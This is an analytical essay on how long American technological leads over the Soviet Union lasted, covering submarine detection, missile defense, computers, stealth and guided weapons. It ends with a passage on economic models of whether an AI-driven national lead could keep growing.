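The American lead in finding submarines lasted much longer than the lead in MIRVs. It began with the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that the Navy started laying on the seabed in the 1950s. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends toward the layer where it moves slowest, and within that layer it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss.

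An early SOSUS array had 40 microphones along 1,000 feet of cable. Combining their signals let operators listen in one direction at a time. Computers on shore then searched for the steady tones of pumps, turbines and propellers, which differed from one class of submarine to another. The system gave patrol aircraft and American attack submarines an area to search, but it could not locate a submarine precisely enough for an attack.

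Geography also helped the Americans track Soviet submarines. The missiles on the *Yankee*-class submarines, which began patrols in the late 1960s, had a range of only about 1,500 miles, so to reach targets in the United States from the Atlantic, the submarines had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans were listening. An American submarine could detect one there and follow it from behind, where the target's own noise made it hard to hear a pursuer. Some followed their targets for an entire patrol, and in 1970 American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing.

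The trailing submarines were meant to sink the Soviet ones before they could fire. This would have been hard even for a very good navy, because a single *Yankee* that escaped could still fire its 16 missiles. If ten missile submarines were at sea and the United States had an independent 95 percent chance of sinking each one in time, it would have had about a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten.

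The Americans also learned to make their own submarines very quiet, by mounting machinery so that it didn't shake the hull and by improving pumps and propellers. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000) explains that the Navy used SOSUS to listen for its own boats, so the people who built microphones and submarines kept pushing each other to improve. The *Sturgeon* class, introduced in 1967, gave up some speed to be quieter. An American official told Congress that there was "no real magic in the technology" of quieting and that the Soviet Union could take the same steps, though not easily.

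Soviet designers began to concentrate on quieting later than the Americans had expected. Cote dates the most successful period of American listening from about 1960 to 1980, and thinks the overall American advantage remained largely intact until the mid-1980s, when the first really quiet Soviet nuclear submarines appeared. The lead therefore lasted 20 to 25 years, compared with four for the atomic bomb.

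### How the Soviet Union narrowed the lead

The first effective answer was a longer-range missile. The *Delta*-class submarines of the 1970s carried missiles that could fly about 4,000 miles, so the submarines could hit the United States from waters near home and no longer had to pass the American listening posts. They stayed in "bastions" such as the Barents Sea, north of Russia, and the Sea of Okhotsk, in the Far East. Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines guarded them there, and the shallow water made listening from a distance much harder.

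The Soviet Union also had help from spies. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling it secrets in the late 1960s, and he and his ring continued until 1985. According to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the Washington defense research group CSBA, the Soviet Union learned from the ring how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. CSBA says the American lead in quieting began to erode in the mid-1970s, about ten years before the date Cote gives. Both dates could be right if Soviet designers needed about ten years to produce quiet submarines after learning how easily theirs could be heard.

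In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, which could shape propellers more precisely and so make them quieter. The Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine*, a review of Cote's study, calls the sale and Walker's spying "major blows". The machines probably mattered less than the spying, because the Soviet Union was already building quieter submarines in the late 1970s and a better propeller doesn't reduce noise from the pumps and turbines.

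The US Navy answered the bastions by preparing to enter them. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that the Navy's Maritime Strategy of the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow early in a war. The Navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985. It also built sensors that it could lay quickly near the bastions and ships that towed long lines of microphones. Soviet planners seem to have taken the threat seriously. They used much of their navy to protect the missile submarines, which left fewer ships and submarines to attack Western shipping.

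### Missile defense

A missile defense nearly useless against a full attack might still help a country that strikes first. A defense that can stop 300 warheads makes little difference against 6,000, but it could stop three-quarters of a retaliatory strike by 400 surviving warheads. The superpowers recognized this danger in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each to two small defensive sites, and later to one. The treaty also removed one of the original reasons for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them.

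In March 1983 President Reagan announced research into a much larger defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". Researchers worked on lasers, particle beams and orbiting interceptors. The United States spent roughly $30 billion over the next ten years without deploying a system. The Soviet Union could have replied with decoys and more warheads, which would probably have cost less than the defense.

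The program still worried Soviet leaders. At a summit in Iceland in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the research stayed in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The next year, Gorbachev dropped this condition for a treaty on shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union never tried to match the program on the same scale, so it is hard to believe the claim by some of Reagan's supporters that the program bankrupted the country.

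### How close the United States came to a disarming strike

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by the political scientists Long and Green (2015), argues that most analysts badly underestimated American intelligence when they concluded that submarines and mobile missiles had made a disarming strike impossible. The United States trailed Soviet submarines, and it reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed and broke several important codes. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled being confident that the fleet could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

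The United States also hunted mobile missiles. The Soviet Union deployed the truck-mounted SS-25 in 1985 and later put some SS-24s on trains. In July 1985 Reagan ordered an urgent program to target mobile missiles, with the goal of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. Intelligence agencies intercepted the crews' radio messages to learn the launchers' routes, which were limited because a 100-ton launcher can use only certain roads. The government also funded a stealthy drone to watch the missiles continuously, but canceled it before it was ready.

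Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded. Ross (2015), in *H-Diplo*, praises their research but expects skeptics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". The objection is fair for the section on mobile missiles, because the most relevant records are still secret. The evidence on submarines is better, although Jeremiah described only the Pacific, and the Soviet Union kept more of its missile submarines in the north.

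Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that it is fairly easy to calculate the effect of an attack on cities and factories, which can't move, but much harder to calculate that of an attack on nuclear forces. A rough sum for 1990 can at least be generous to the attacker. Podvig's figures give the Soviet Union 1,077 ICBMs in silos and 321 on trucks and trains. Suppose the United States destroyed every submarine and bomber, 95 percent of the silos and 75 percent of the mobile missiles:

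| | Before the attack | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 1,077 | 54 |
| Mobile missiles | 321 | 80 |
| Total | 1,398 | 134 |

Many of those 134 missiles would have carried several warheads. The United States would have done better against the force of 1979, when few Soviet silos were as strong as Americans believed, but Podvig estimates that about 300 ICBMs would have survived even then. The Soviet Union might also have fired before the American warheads arrived. It had cut its launch time from hours to minutes, and its warning satellites were fully operational by 1982.

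The attacker's best hope was probably to stop the surviving crews from receiving orders. Long and Green cite a report that the United States had found a way to block orders from the Soviet high command to its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the weakness later. In the mid-1980s it also deployed a few missiles, called Perimeter, that would broadcast launch orders as they flew over the country. No president could have been sure that such a weakness still existed on the day of an attack.

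After 1965, the United States was probably never close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union thoroughly enough to avoid losing many cities. In the early 1970s it may have been close to being able to sink most of the Soviet missile submarines at sea, but by then the Soviet Union had more than a thousand ICBMs on land.

The argument became more serious after the Cold War, as Russia's forces shrank and American accuracy improved. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press concluded that the odds of a successful American first strike on Russia or China had become very good. Lieber and Press (2017) later warned that better accuracy and sensors make nuclear forces more vulnerable just as arms treaties reduce the number of targets an attacker has to destroy.

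Skeptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that the United States had not studied the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and that aircraft with ordinary bombs need to know a launcher's position much more precisely than a nuclear attacker would. But a nuclear attacker has to destroy nearly every launcher, so the Scud hunt is still a useful warning.

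New technology might also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years, partly because a country can install sensors and defenses near its own coast more easily than an enemy can. For missiles on land, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that small satellites and machine learning could help an attacker track mobile launchers, but could also help the defender deceive the attacker and keep its own communications working.

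An attacker has the best chance against a small force, and for decades China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the United States. Long and Green predicted in 2015 that China would not accept such inferiority forever. In 2021 commercial satellite photographs showed that it was building about 300 new missile silos.

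## Electronics, precision weapons and stealth: the longest leads

The United States led the Soviet Union in computers and microchips from the 1950s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. This is the century's best example of a lead that lasted decades and affected a whole rivalry. The accurate missiles and undersea listening systems of the later Cold War depended on both technologies, and from the 1970s the United States also used electronics to build guided bombs and stealth aircraft.

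### Soviet computers

Soviet scientists were not far behind at first. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had an electronic computer working by 1951, when only a few countries had one. But the Soviet Union lagged in manufacturing. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet plants began producing computers in 1955, at least three years after American ones. They made about 5,200 between 1955 and 1969, while the United States made about 90,000. In 1970, Soviet plants made about 800 and the United States about 16,000.

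Soviet workers assembled the computers largely by hand, in batches of about twenty. No two Ural-2 computers were exactly alike, so a program written for one might not run on another. Factories earned rewards for meeting production targets but not for helping customers, who often had to install and repair the computers themselves. Their repairs made the machines even less alike.

Secrecy also kept computers from spreading. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, recounts how Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed in 1959 that civilian planners use the armed forces' computers through a national network. The military rejected the idea and dismissed him, and he lost his party membership.

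The American industry depended on government money too. Federal agencies bought computing technology long before most businesses could afford it, according to CSIS's *Tech-Politik*. But the money went to many universities and competing companies, which could then look for other customers.

### Copying IBM

In the 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360, which first reached customers in 1965. The decision officially dates from December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with its allies. However, Holland (1974) reports in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3* that a senior Soviet official had leaked the plan about five years earlier.

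The choice was sensible in some ways. Different models of the System/360 could run the same programs, which different Soviet computers often could not. The IBM design was also proven in mass production and came with the world's largest collection of software.

According to *Time*, KGB agents apparently took one of the machines from West Germany in the late 1960s. But the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concludes that IBM's technical documents, some of them openly available, helped more than the hardware did. Soviet electronic parts differed from IBM's, so engineers had to design their own circuits to do the same job. Hungarian users failed to run an IBM program on one Soviet model, but an East German model ran IBM's operating system unchanged.

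The first Ryad computers appeared seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated, and so did the second family, based on IBM's System/370. Copying can't start until the original exists, and the copier then has to obtain the design, understand it, adapt it to local parts and set up production. If this takes seven years every time, the lag stays at seven years. Switching to another design also gets harder, because customers build up programs that run only on the copied one.

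Copying IBM probably did more to preserve the Soviet lag in computing than to cause it. Lebedev opposed the copying, and some Russian engineers have since blamed it for ruining a promising industry, but Soviet engineers were at least as far behind when they designed their own machines. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes the main independent project, Elbrus, as a design for up to ten processors working together, but a source who knew of several finished machines said that one had two processors and the rest had only one. The United States had delivered its first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet one before 1985.

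The CIA's estimates over three decades differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Date | What is compared | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Start of computer production | At least 3 years |
| 1975 (forecast made in 1971) | A computer suitable for economic data | 11 years |
| Mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | About 7 years |
| 1984 | Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| 1984 | Microprocessors and minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
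| 1984 | Mainframes (large office computers) | 7 to 8 years |
| 1984 | Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| 1984 | Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Late 1980s (forecast made in 1980) | General-purpose computers | About 15 years |

The figures for 1984 mostly compare the dates when each side first delivered a similar product, so they leave out how many each side made and how well the products worked. For mainframes, the CIA thought that including quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the gap. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, probably between 100 and 1,000 times the Soviet number. Low output also slowed Soviet improvement, because manufacturers that make millions of chips quickly learn which production steps ruin the most.

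The CIA had often overestimated Soviet weapons, but Soviet experts were no more optimistic about their country's computers than the agency was. Janouch writes in *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science* of hearing several versions of a Moscow joke in which visiting Japanese experts, who had thought the Soviet Union was 15 or 20 years behind, conclude that it is behind forever.

### Export controls and spying

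The United States and its allies restricted sales to the communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a group of NATO members and Japan. Its list eventually included more than 500 items. The allies argued about it constantly, and Britain in particular used exceptions to sell computers. During the détente of the early 1970s, the United States allowed more sales on condition that Western inspectors could check how the buyers used the machines. In 1976 an official American panel recommended focusing less on the machines and more on the know-how to make them.

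One sale suggests that the panel was right about know-how but perhaps too worried about how easily it would spread. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, a tough but expensive type of computer memory, along with enough documentation to build more factories. The plant had the capacity to make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of what it could have made. The CIA attributed this to poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making this type of memory in 1976.

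Export controls therefore probably lengthened the Soviet lag without being its main cause. They may have mattered most for integrated circuits. The Soviet Union tried repeatedly to buy whole chip factories, and in 1971 the CIA reported that the controls had so far stopped it.

The Soviet Union also relied heavily on stolen technology, which made it an easy target for deception. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence a list of what Soviet spies were trying to collect. According to Leese, the CIA then let the KGB steal misleading documents, including some suggesting that American laser weapons worked far better than they did.

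### Guided bombs

A laser-guided bomb has a light sensor in its nose. Someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the bomb's electronics move its fins to steer toward the reflected light. American aircraft had attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times without destroying it. In May 1972 fourteen aircraft with laser-guided bombs knocked one of its spans off its supports.

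If each bomb has a 2 percent chance of hitting a bridge, a force needs 114 bombs for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. At 60 percent per bomb, it needs three. It can therefore send fewer aircraft over the target, which reduces its losses.

The Soviet Union had laser-guided bombs by the mid-1970s, so the United States never had a long monopoly on the basic weapon. It was further ahead in the sensors and computers that find targets and direct weapons to them. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) describes how Harold Brown, the secretary of defense from 1977 to 1981, and William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, used such electronics in an "offset strategy". Soviet forces outnumbered NATO's in Europe, and nuclear weapons no longer made up for the difference because the two sides now had roughly equal nuclear forces. Brown and Perry hoped to offset the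 Soviet advantage in numbers with better conventional weapons.

### How stealth works

Radar-guided missiles were becoming a serious danger to aircraft. In Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Soviet-made defenses shot down many American-made planes. In 1974, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program to cut by 90 percent the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft.

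Hiding an aircraft from radar required very large reductions in its *radar cross-section*, which measures how strongly it reflects radar waves back to the radar. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the detection distance grows only with the fourth root of the cross-section. Making the cross-section 10 times smaller shortens the distance by just 44 percent. To shorten it by 90 percent, designers had to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Each radar would then cover only a hundredth of its former area, so a defender would need about a hundred times as many radars to leave no gaps.

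Designers reduced the aircraft's radar reflection mostly by shaping it to reflect waves away from the radar, and partly by using materials that absorb the waves. They needed computers to calculate the reflections. The aircraft also needed computers to fly, because the best shapes were aerodynamically unstable and a pilot could not make corrections fast enough.

Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out an important part of the theory behind stealth and published it openly in Russian. The US Air Force translated his work, and American design teams used it, especially at the aircraft company Northrop. The Soviet Union had the theory first but lacked the computers and factories to exploit it. The resulting American attack aircraft, Lockheed's F-117, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the US government kept it secret until 1988.

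### Soviet fears

Soviet military theorists saw the importance of precision weapons early, in some ways before the Americans did. In the 1970s they wrote about a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors, computers and guided weapons would work together to find and destroy targets quickly. An American program called Assault Breaker was meant to do this, using radar to follow columns of Soviet tanks far behind the front and missiles to scatter small guided bombs over them. In 1979 the Soviet military simulated Assault Breaker in a war game and found that its own strategy for Europe would fail if the system worked as claimed.

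The American journalist and former official Leslie Gelb recalled in 1992 that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, had told him in 1983, "We will never be able to catch up with you in modern arms" without an economic revolution. Ogarkov also wondered whether an economic revolution was possible without a political one. He said that American children played with computers, while some offices in the Soviet defense ministry had none.

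Ogarkov wanted more money for the armed forces, so he had a reason to emphasize the gap, and Gelb was recalling their conversation nine years later. But the war game and the Soviet theorists' writings suggest the worry was real. The leadership demoted Ogarkov in September 1984 and did not give him the spending he wanted.

### The Gulf War

In January 1991 an American-led coalition attacked Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, with mostly Soviet equipment and extensive air defenses. The coalition bombed for more than five weeks and then defeated the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. About 240 of the coalition's roughly 795,000 troops died in the fighting. The coalition lost 38 airplanes in combat but no F-117s, even though they flew over Baghdad from the first night.

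Guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the bombs and missiles the coalition used. The F-117s flew about 2 percent of the attack missions but hit a much larger share of the most important targets. The Pentagon at first said that 80 percent of the F-117s' bombs had hit. The General Accounting Office, which audits the American government, later put the figure between 41 and 60 percent. Even 41 percent was very good by earlier standards.

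The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone cannot explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. Some American Marines fought in tanks designed around 1960 and also lost few people. Iraqi troops had dug their positions badly and often failed to post sentries, so American crews could take full advantage of their better sights and guns. Against a more skillful army, American forces with the same weapons would have lost more people.

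The coalition would almost certainly have won without stealth or guided bombs, because it had far more aircraft, better troops and a much larger economy behind it. The lead therefore made victory easier but probably did not decide the war. It also did not remove Saddam Hussein, who ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

### A lead of 34 years

The table dates the American lead in stealth from three milestones. The first American aircraft to fly was a small prototype called Have Blue.

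| Milestone | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a stealth aircraft | December 1977 | January 2011 (J-20) | January 2010 (Su-57) |
| First stealth aircraft in service | October 1983 (F-117) | September 2017 (J-20) | December 2020 (Su-57) |
| First stealth fighter in service | December 2005 (F-22) | September 2017 (J-20) | December 2020 (Su-57) |

The United States reached the second milestone 34 years before China and 37 years before Russia. But the F-117 could only attack ground targets, and the newer aircraft can also fight other planes. If we compare only fighters, the leads shrink to 12 and 15 years. Even the 12-year lead is more than twice as long as any gap in Bostrom's table of nuclear and rocket races.

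*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) attributes such long leads to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. Each added part can interfere with many others, and a tiny mistake can ruin the result. Three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made one stealth aircraft visible to radar.

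In their view, a country can copy a weapon cheaply only if it already has suitable industries and can easily learn how the original builders did it. Both conditions have become harder to meet. In the First World War, a car company could switch to building tanks or aircraft engines, but hardly any civilian factory can make a stealth aircraft today. Much of the knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning people have learned it by experience and can't fully write it down. It is spread across thousands of engineers, so a spy who steals the drawings or recruits one engineer gets only a small part. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory deals with different obstacles, which concern money and reorganization.

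The United States has had trouble reproducing its own technology. In the 1990s and 2000s, it needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a nuclear warhead material it had produced in the 1980s, because most of the people who knew the process had left.

The main evidence that these leads lasted longer is a comparison of Germany's effort to match the *Dreadnought* with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Germany took three to five years, although it had little experience of building large warships. At Jutland 2.3 percent of German shells hit, about the same as the British 2.45 percent. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers stole about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including stealth designs, and it obtained parts of an F-117 that Serbia had shot down in 1999. It still needed about twenty years, and in 2019 its J-20 was inferior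 to the F-22. China spent some $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine it wanted for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

Gilli and Gilli say that copying saved China only 14 to 20 percent of the cost of each plane, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the *Dreadnought* is a poor comparison for stealth. The ship combined existing technologies in a new way, and other navies already had the same idea, while stealth required new research. Precision-guided weapons would be a closer parallel to the *Dreadnought*, and China seems to have mastered them more easily than stealth. Cruise and ballistic missiles have also spread to many countries.

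This objection limits the theory without refuting it. Complexity may well slow the copying of a few very difficult machines, such as stealth aircraft and quiet submarines, while simpler weapons that can threaten them spread quickly. Some of China's extra delay in the comparison with Germany probably came from its starting point, because Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries and China in the 1990s was still poor. China had built roughly 300 J-20s by 2025 and flew two more advanced designs in December 2024, so the lead in fighters is now much smaller than when Gilli and Gilli wrote.

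The United States may still have an advantage in experience. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) points out that American designers know their aircraft worked against real air defenses, and can use retired F-117s as practice targets. Chinese stealth aircraft have not been tested in this way, though that doesn't mean they would fail. China has also tried to counter stealth with low-frequency radars and other sensors. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), these are still unproven or have problems such as poor accuracy.

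### Did electronics decide the Cold War?

The Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up at the end of 1991. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline explains most of the Soviet retreat. By American estimates, Soviet growth fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s. Leese puts Soviet military spending at 10 to 15 percent of national output and the cost of supporting allies and clients at another 3 percent.

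Brooks and Wohlforth also point out that Western and Japanese firms increasingly shared research and production of advanced products across borders, because no single country could do everything well. The Soviet Union was almost completely cut off from these networks, so isolation hurt it more in the 1980s than it had in the 1950s. Many conservative officials and generals also accepted the need to cut back, which suggests that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, was responding to pressures any leader would have felt.

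Other scholars put more weight on Gorbachev himself. Robert English replied to Brooks and Wohlforth that a different leader could have kept the system going for years, and that Gorbachev's circle had come to reject the Cold War partly for non-economic reasons. Archie Brown makes a similar case in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996). Gorbachev allowed contested elections and public criticism, and refused to use the army to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. A shortage of computers did not force him to do any of this. China's leaders faced a larger technological gap and chose to reform the economy while keeping political control.

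Nationalism is a better explanation for the Soviet breakup itself. Mark Beissinger's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) traces how successful protests in one republic encouraged protests in others. In December 1991, when the Cold War was largely over, more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine chose independence.

To some extent, these accounts explain different events. Economic and technological decline helps explain why Soviet leaders wanted to end an expensive rivalry, while Gorbachev's choices and nationalism help explain why the attempt destroyed the state. The lag in computers cannot explain the timing, because it was already large in 1970, when Soviet power was still growing.

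It is also hard to imagine the Cold War without the American lead in electronics but with everything else the same. To mass-produce good computers, the Soviet Union would have needed better factories, less secrecy and managers with a reason to innovate, and a country with those might not have been in decline. The lead resulted partly from Soviet weakness and also contributed to it. It probably helped to decide the rivalry, but as one part of a much larger economic advantage.

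### Japan's memory chips

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers a way to connect electronics with economic power. Ding argues that a country gains most by spreading general-purpose technologies through its whole economy, even if others invent them or make the parts. This takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers who know how to use the technology. He thinks it matters more than dominating the newest industries and collecting most of their profits, which a common theory credits for a country's rise.

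A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose chip-making is 1 percent of a country's output. If the industry doubles, the economy grows by 1 percent. If computers raise productivity by 5 percent in industries that make up 60 percent of output, the economy grows by 3 percent, no matter which country made the chips.

Japan is Ding's main modern case. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's DRAMs, the standard memory chips, and Intel stopped making them in 1985. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara claimed that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

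Neither happened. South Korean companies took over much of the memory market in the 1990s. More importantly for Ding, American businesses adopted computers more widely than Japanese ones, and American universities trained many more software engineers. The American economy grew by about 3 percent a year in the 1990s, and Japan's by about 1 percent.

Japan's property and stock markets also collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and a long banking crisis followed, so slow adoption of computers can explain only part of its stagnation. The United States was both a leading inventor and a heavy user of computer technology, so the two advantages are hard to separate.

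The Soviet Union fits the theory better. According to CSIS, by 1991 it had the world's largest scientific community and perhaps half the world's engineers. It was very good at mathematics and produced an important part of the theory behind stealth. But it never got enough reliable computers into ordinary factories and offices.

### What the leads could not do

The American lead in stealth and precision weapons never put the Soviet Union, Russia or China at the mercy of the United States. For a lag of 34 years, the window formula, *L* + *D* − *P*, would give a window of decades only if the rival needed its own stealth aircraft to deter an attack. The Soviet Union could already deter one with nuclear missiles. Since 1991 the United States has used its guided weapons against the governments of countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq, Serbia and Libya. It has not attacked North Korea,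 which tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Nuclear weapons protect a country from conquest better than from smaller attacks. In May 2025 India fired guided missiles at air bases in Pakistan, though both countries have nuclear weapons. American officials said Pakistan used Chinese-made fighters to shoot down at least two Indian aircraft in the same fighting.

Guided weapons have also become much cheaper, largely because they now use ordinary commercial electronics. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Cheap weapons may eventually threaten stealth aircraft too. During Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, Chinese internet users published advice on using low-cost systems against the F-35, America's newer stealth fighter, according to IntelliNews' *China's invisible hand in Iran's F-35 success*.

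In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on trucks and launched them at several air bases. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten military aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no stealth aircraft or nuclear weapons. The attack left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched, and the war continued.

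## When a lead could grow instead of shrink: models and the argument about AI

The Soviet Union copied two generations of IBM computers and was seven to eight years behind both times. Most of the century's other leads shrank because the side behind could spy, buy, copy or work harder. A lead grows only if being ahead speeds up the leader more than copying and extra effort speed up the follower. Some writers on AI think very advanced AI would have this effect. They and their critics use the twentieth-century races as evidence.

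### Whether the leader or the follower works harder

In the standard economic models of a patent race, the firm in front usually spends more on research than its rival. Only the first to finish gets the patent, so a firm that has fallen far behind has little reason to continue. Both firms try hardest when the race is close.

The follower in a military race has more reason to continue, because a state that comes second still faces the winner's weapon. A second country's atomic bomb, for example, is valuable because it can deter the first country from using its own. Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) models such races, with each state's research effort depending on how far ahead or behind it is.

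Countries that fell behind in past races sometimes worked harder and sometimes gave up. After 1945 the United States let its atomic weapons complex shrink while the Soviet Union was starting a crash program. The United States also worked harder in response to Sputnik. But Germany gave up trying to keep pace with Britain in battleships in about 1912, and the Soviet Union gave up on landing people on the Moon. Followers seem to have kept going when they thought their survival was at stake and stopped when they had something more urgent to pay for.

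Effort alone changes a lead slowly. Suppose two countries each make ten advances a year and the leader is ten advances ahead. If the leader slows to nine a year and the follower speeds up to eleven, the gap closes in five years. With those rates reversed, it doubles in the same time. The gap could grow much faster if each advance made the next one easier for the leader.

### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

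*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, models leads of this kind. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that keeps widening until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance. This is a lower standard than Bostrom's because Sytsma does not assume that the leader could turn the advantage into military control.

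The model has two blocs of countries and assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any work a person can do. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (*x*), in how widely they use AI (*z*), in hardware (*h*) and in income (*y*). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means equality, and doubling the gap squares the ratio. A twofold advantage becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold. In slightly simplified form, the yearly changes are:

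- change in *x* = *a* × *x* + *β* × *z*
- change in *z* = *ρ* × *x* + *b* × *z*, minus a penalty if *z* is larger than *h*
- change in *h* = *μ* × *y* + *c* × *h*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* determine how each gap would change by itself. If *a* is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap every five years. If *a* is 0.1, the gap doubles every seven years, because better AI helps the leader build better AI. The other three numbers link the gaps: *β* is how much a bloc learns from using its AI, *ρ* is how much better AI leads to wider use, and *μ* is how much extra income goes into hardware. The leader also gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades.

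The lead can become permanent in three ways:

1. AI improves itself, so that *a* is above zero.
2. Learning and use reinforce each other faster than copying and saturation close the gaps, so that *β* × *ρ* is larger than *a* × *b*, even though *a* and *b* are both negative.
3. Hardware is scarce, but the leader's extra income buys enough of it to keep the learning going. This happens when *β* × *μ* is larger than *a* × (*c* + *μ*).

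Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. Raising both to 0.3 makes their product 0.09, and the gaps eventually double about every seven years. A moderate increase in *β* and *ρ* therefore turns a fading lead into a permanent one, even though the follower copies just as well in both cases.

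The hardware route depends on investment in a similar way. With *a* and *c* at −0.2 and *β* at 0.9, the lead fades if *μ* is 0.01, which corresponds to extra hardware spending of roughly 1 percent of national output a year, and grows if *μ* is 0.05, or roughly 5 percent. American chipmakers had a mild version of this advantage over Soviet ones, because their large sales paid for new factories.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. Added together, the published results are:

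| Result after 20 years | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lead was of the fading kind | 844 | 21 percent |
| The lead was of the growing kind, but the income gap was less than a hundredfold | 1,132 | 28 percent |
| The income gap had reached a hundredfold | 2,024 | 51 percent |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Every value of *a* between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, which meant that AI improved itself in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. About 78 percent of the runs with self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Nearly all the hundredfold gaps in those other runs came through investment in hardware.

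The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speedup as a lasting advantage. The second assumption comes close to assuming the answer, since the dispute is about how much of such an advantage the leader could keep.

A longer head start made a very large gap more likely but hardly changed the chance that the gap would grow. When investment adjusted quickly, a 3-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 percent of runs, and a 24-month head start did so in 62 percent. In both cases, the lead faded in about 20 percent of runs. Hundredfold gaps took about ten years on average to develop with self-improving AI, and longer without it.

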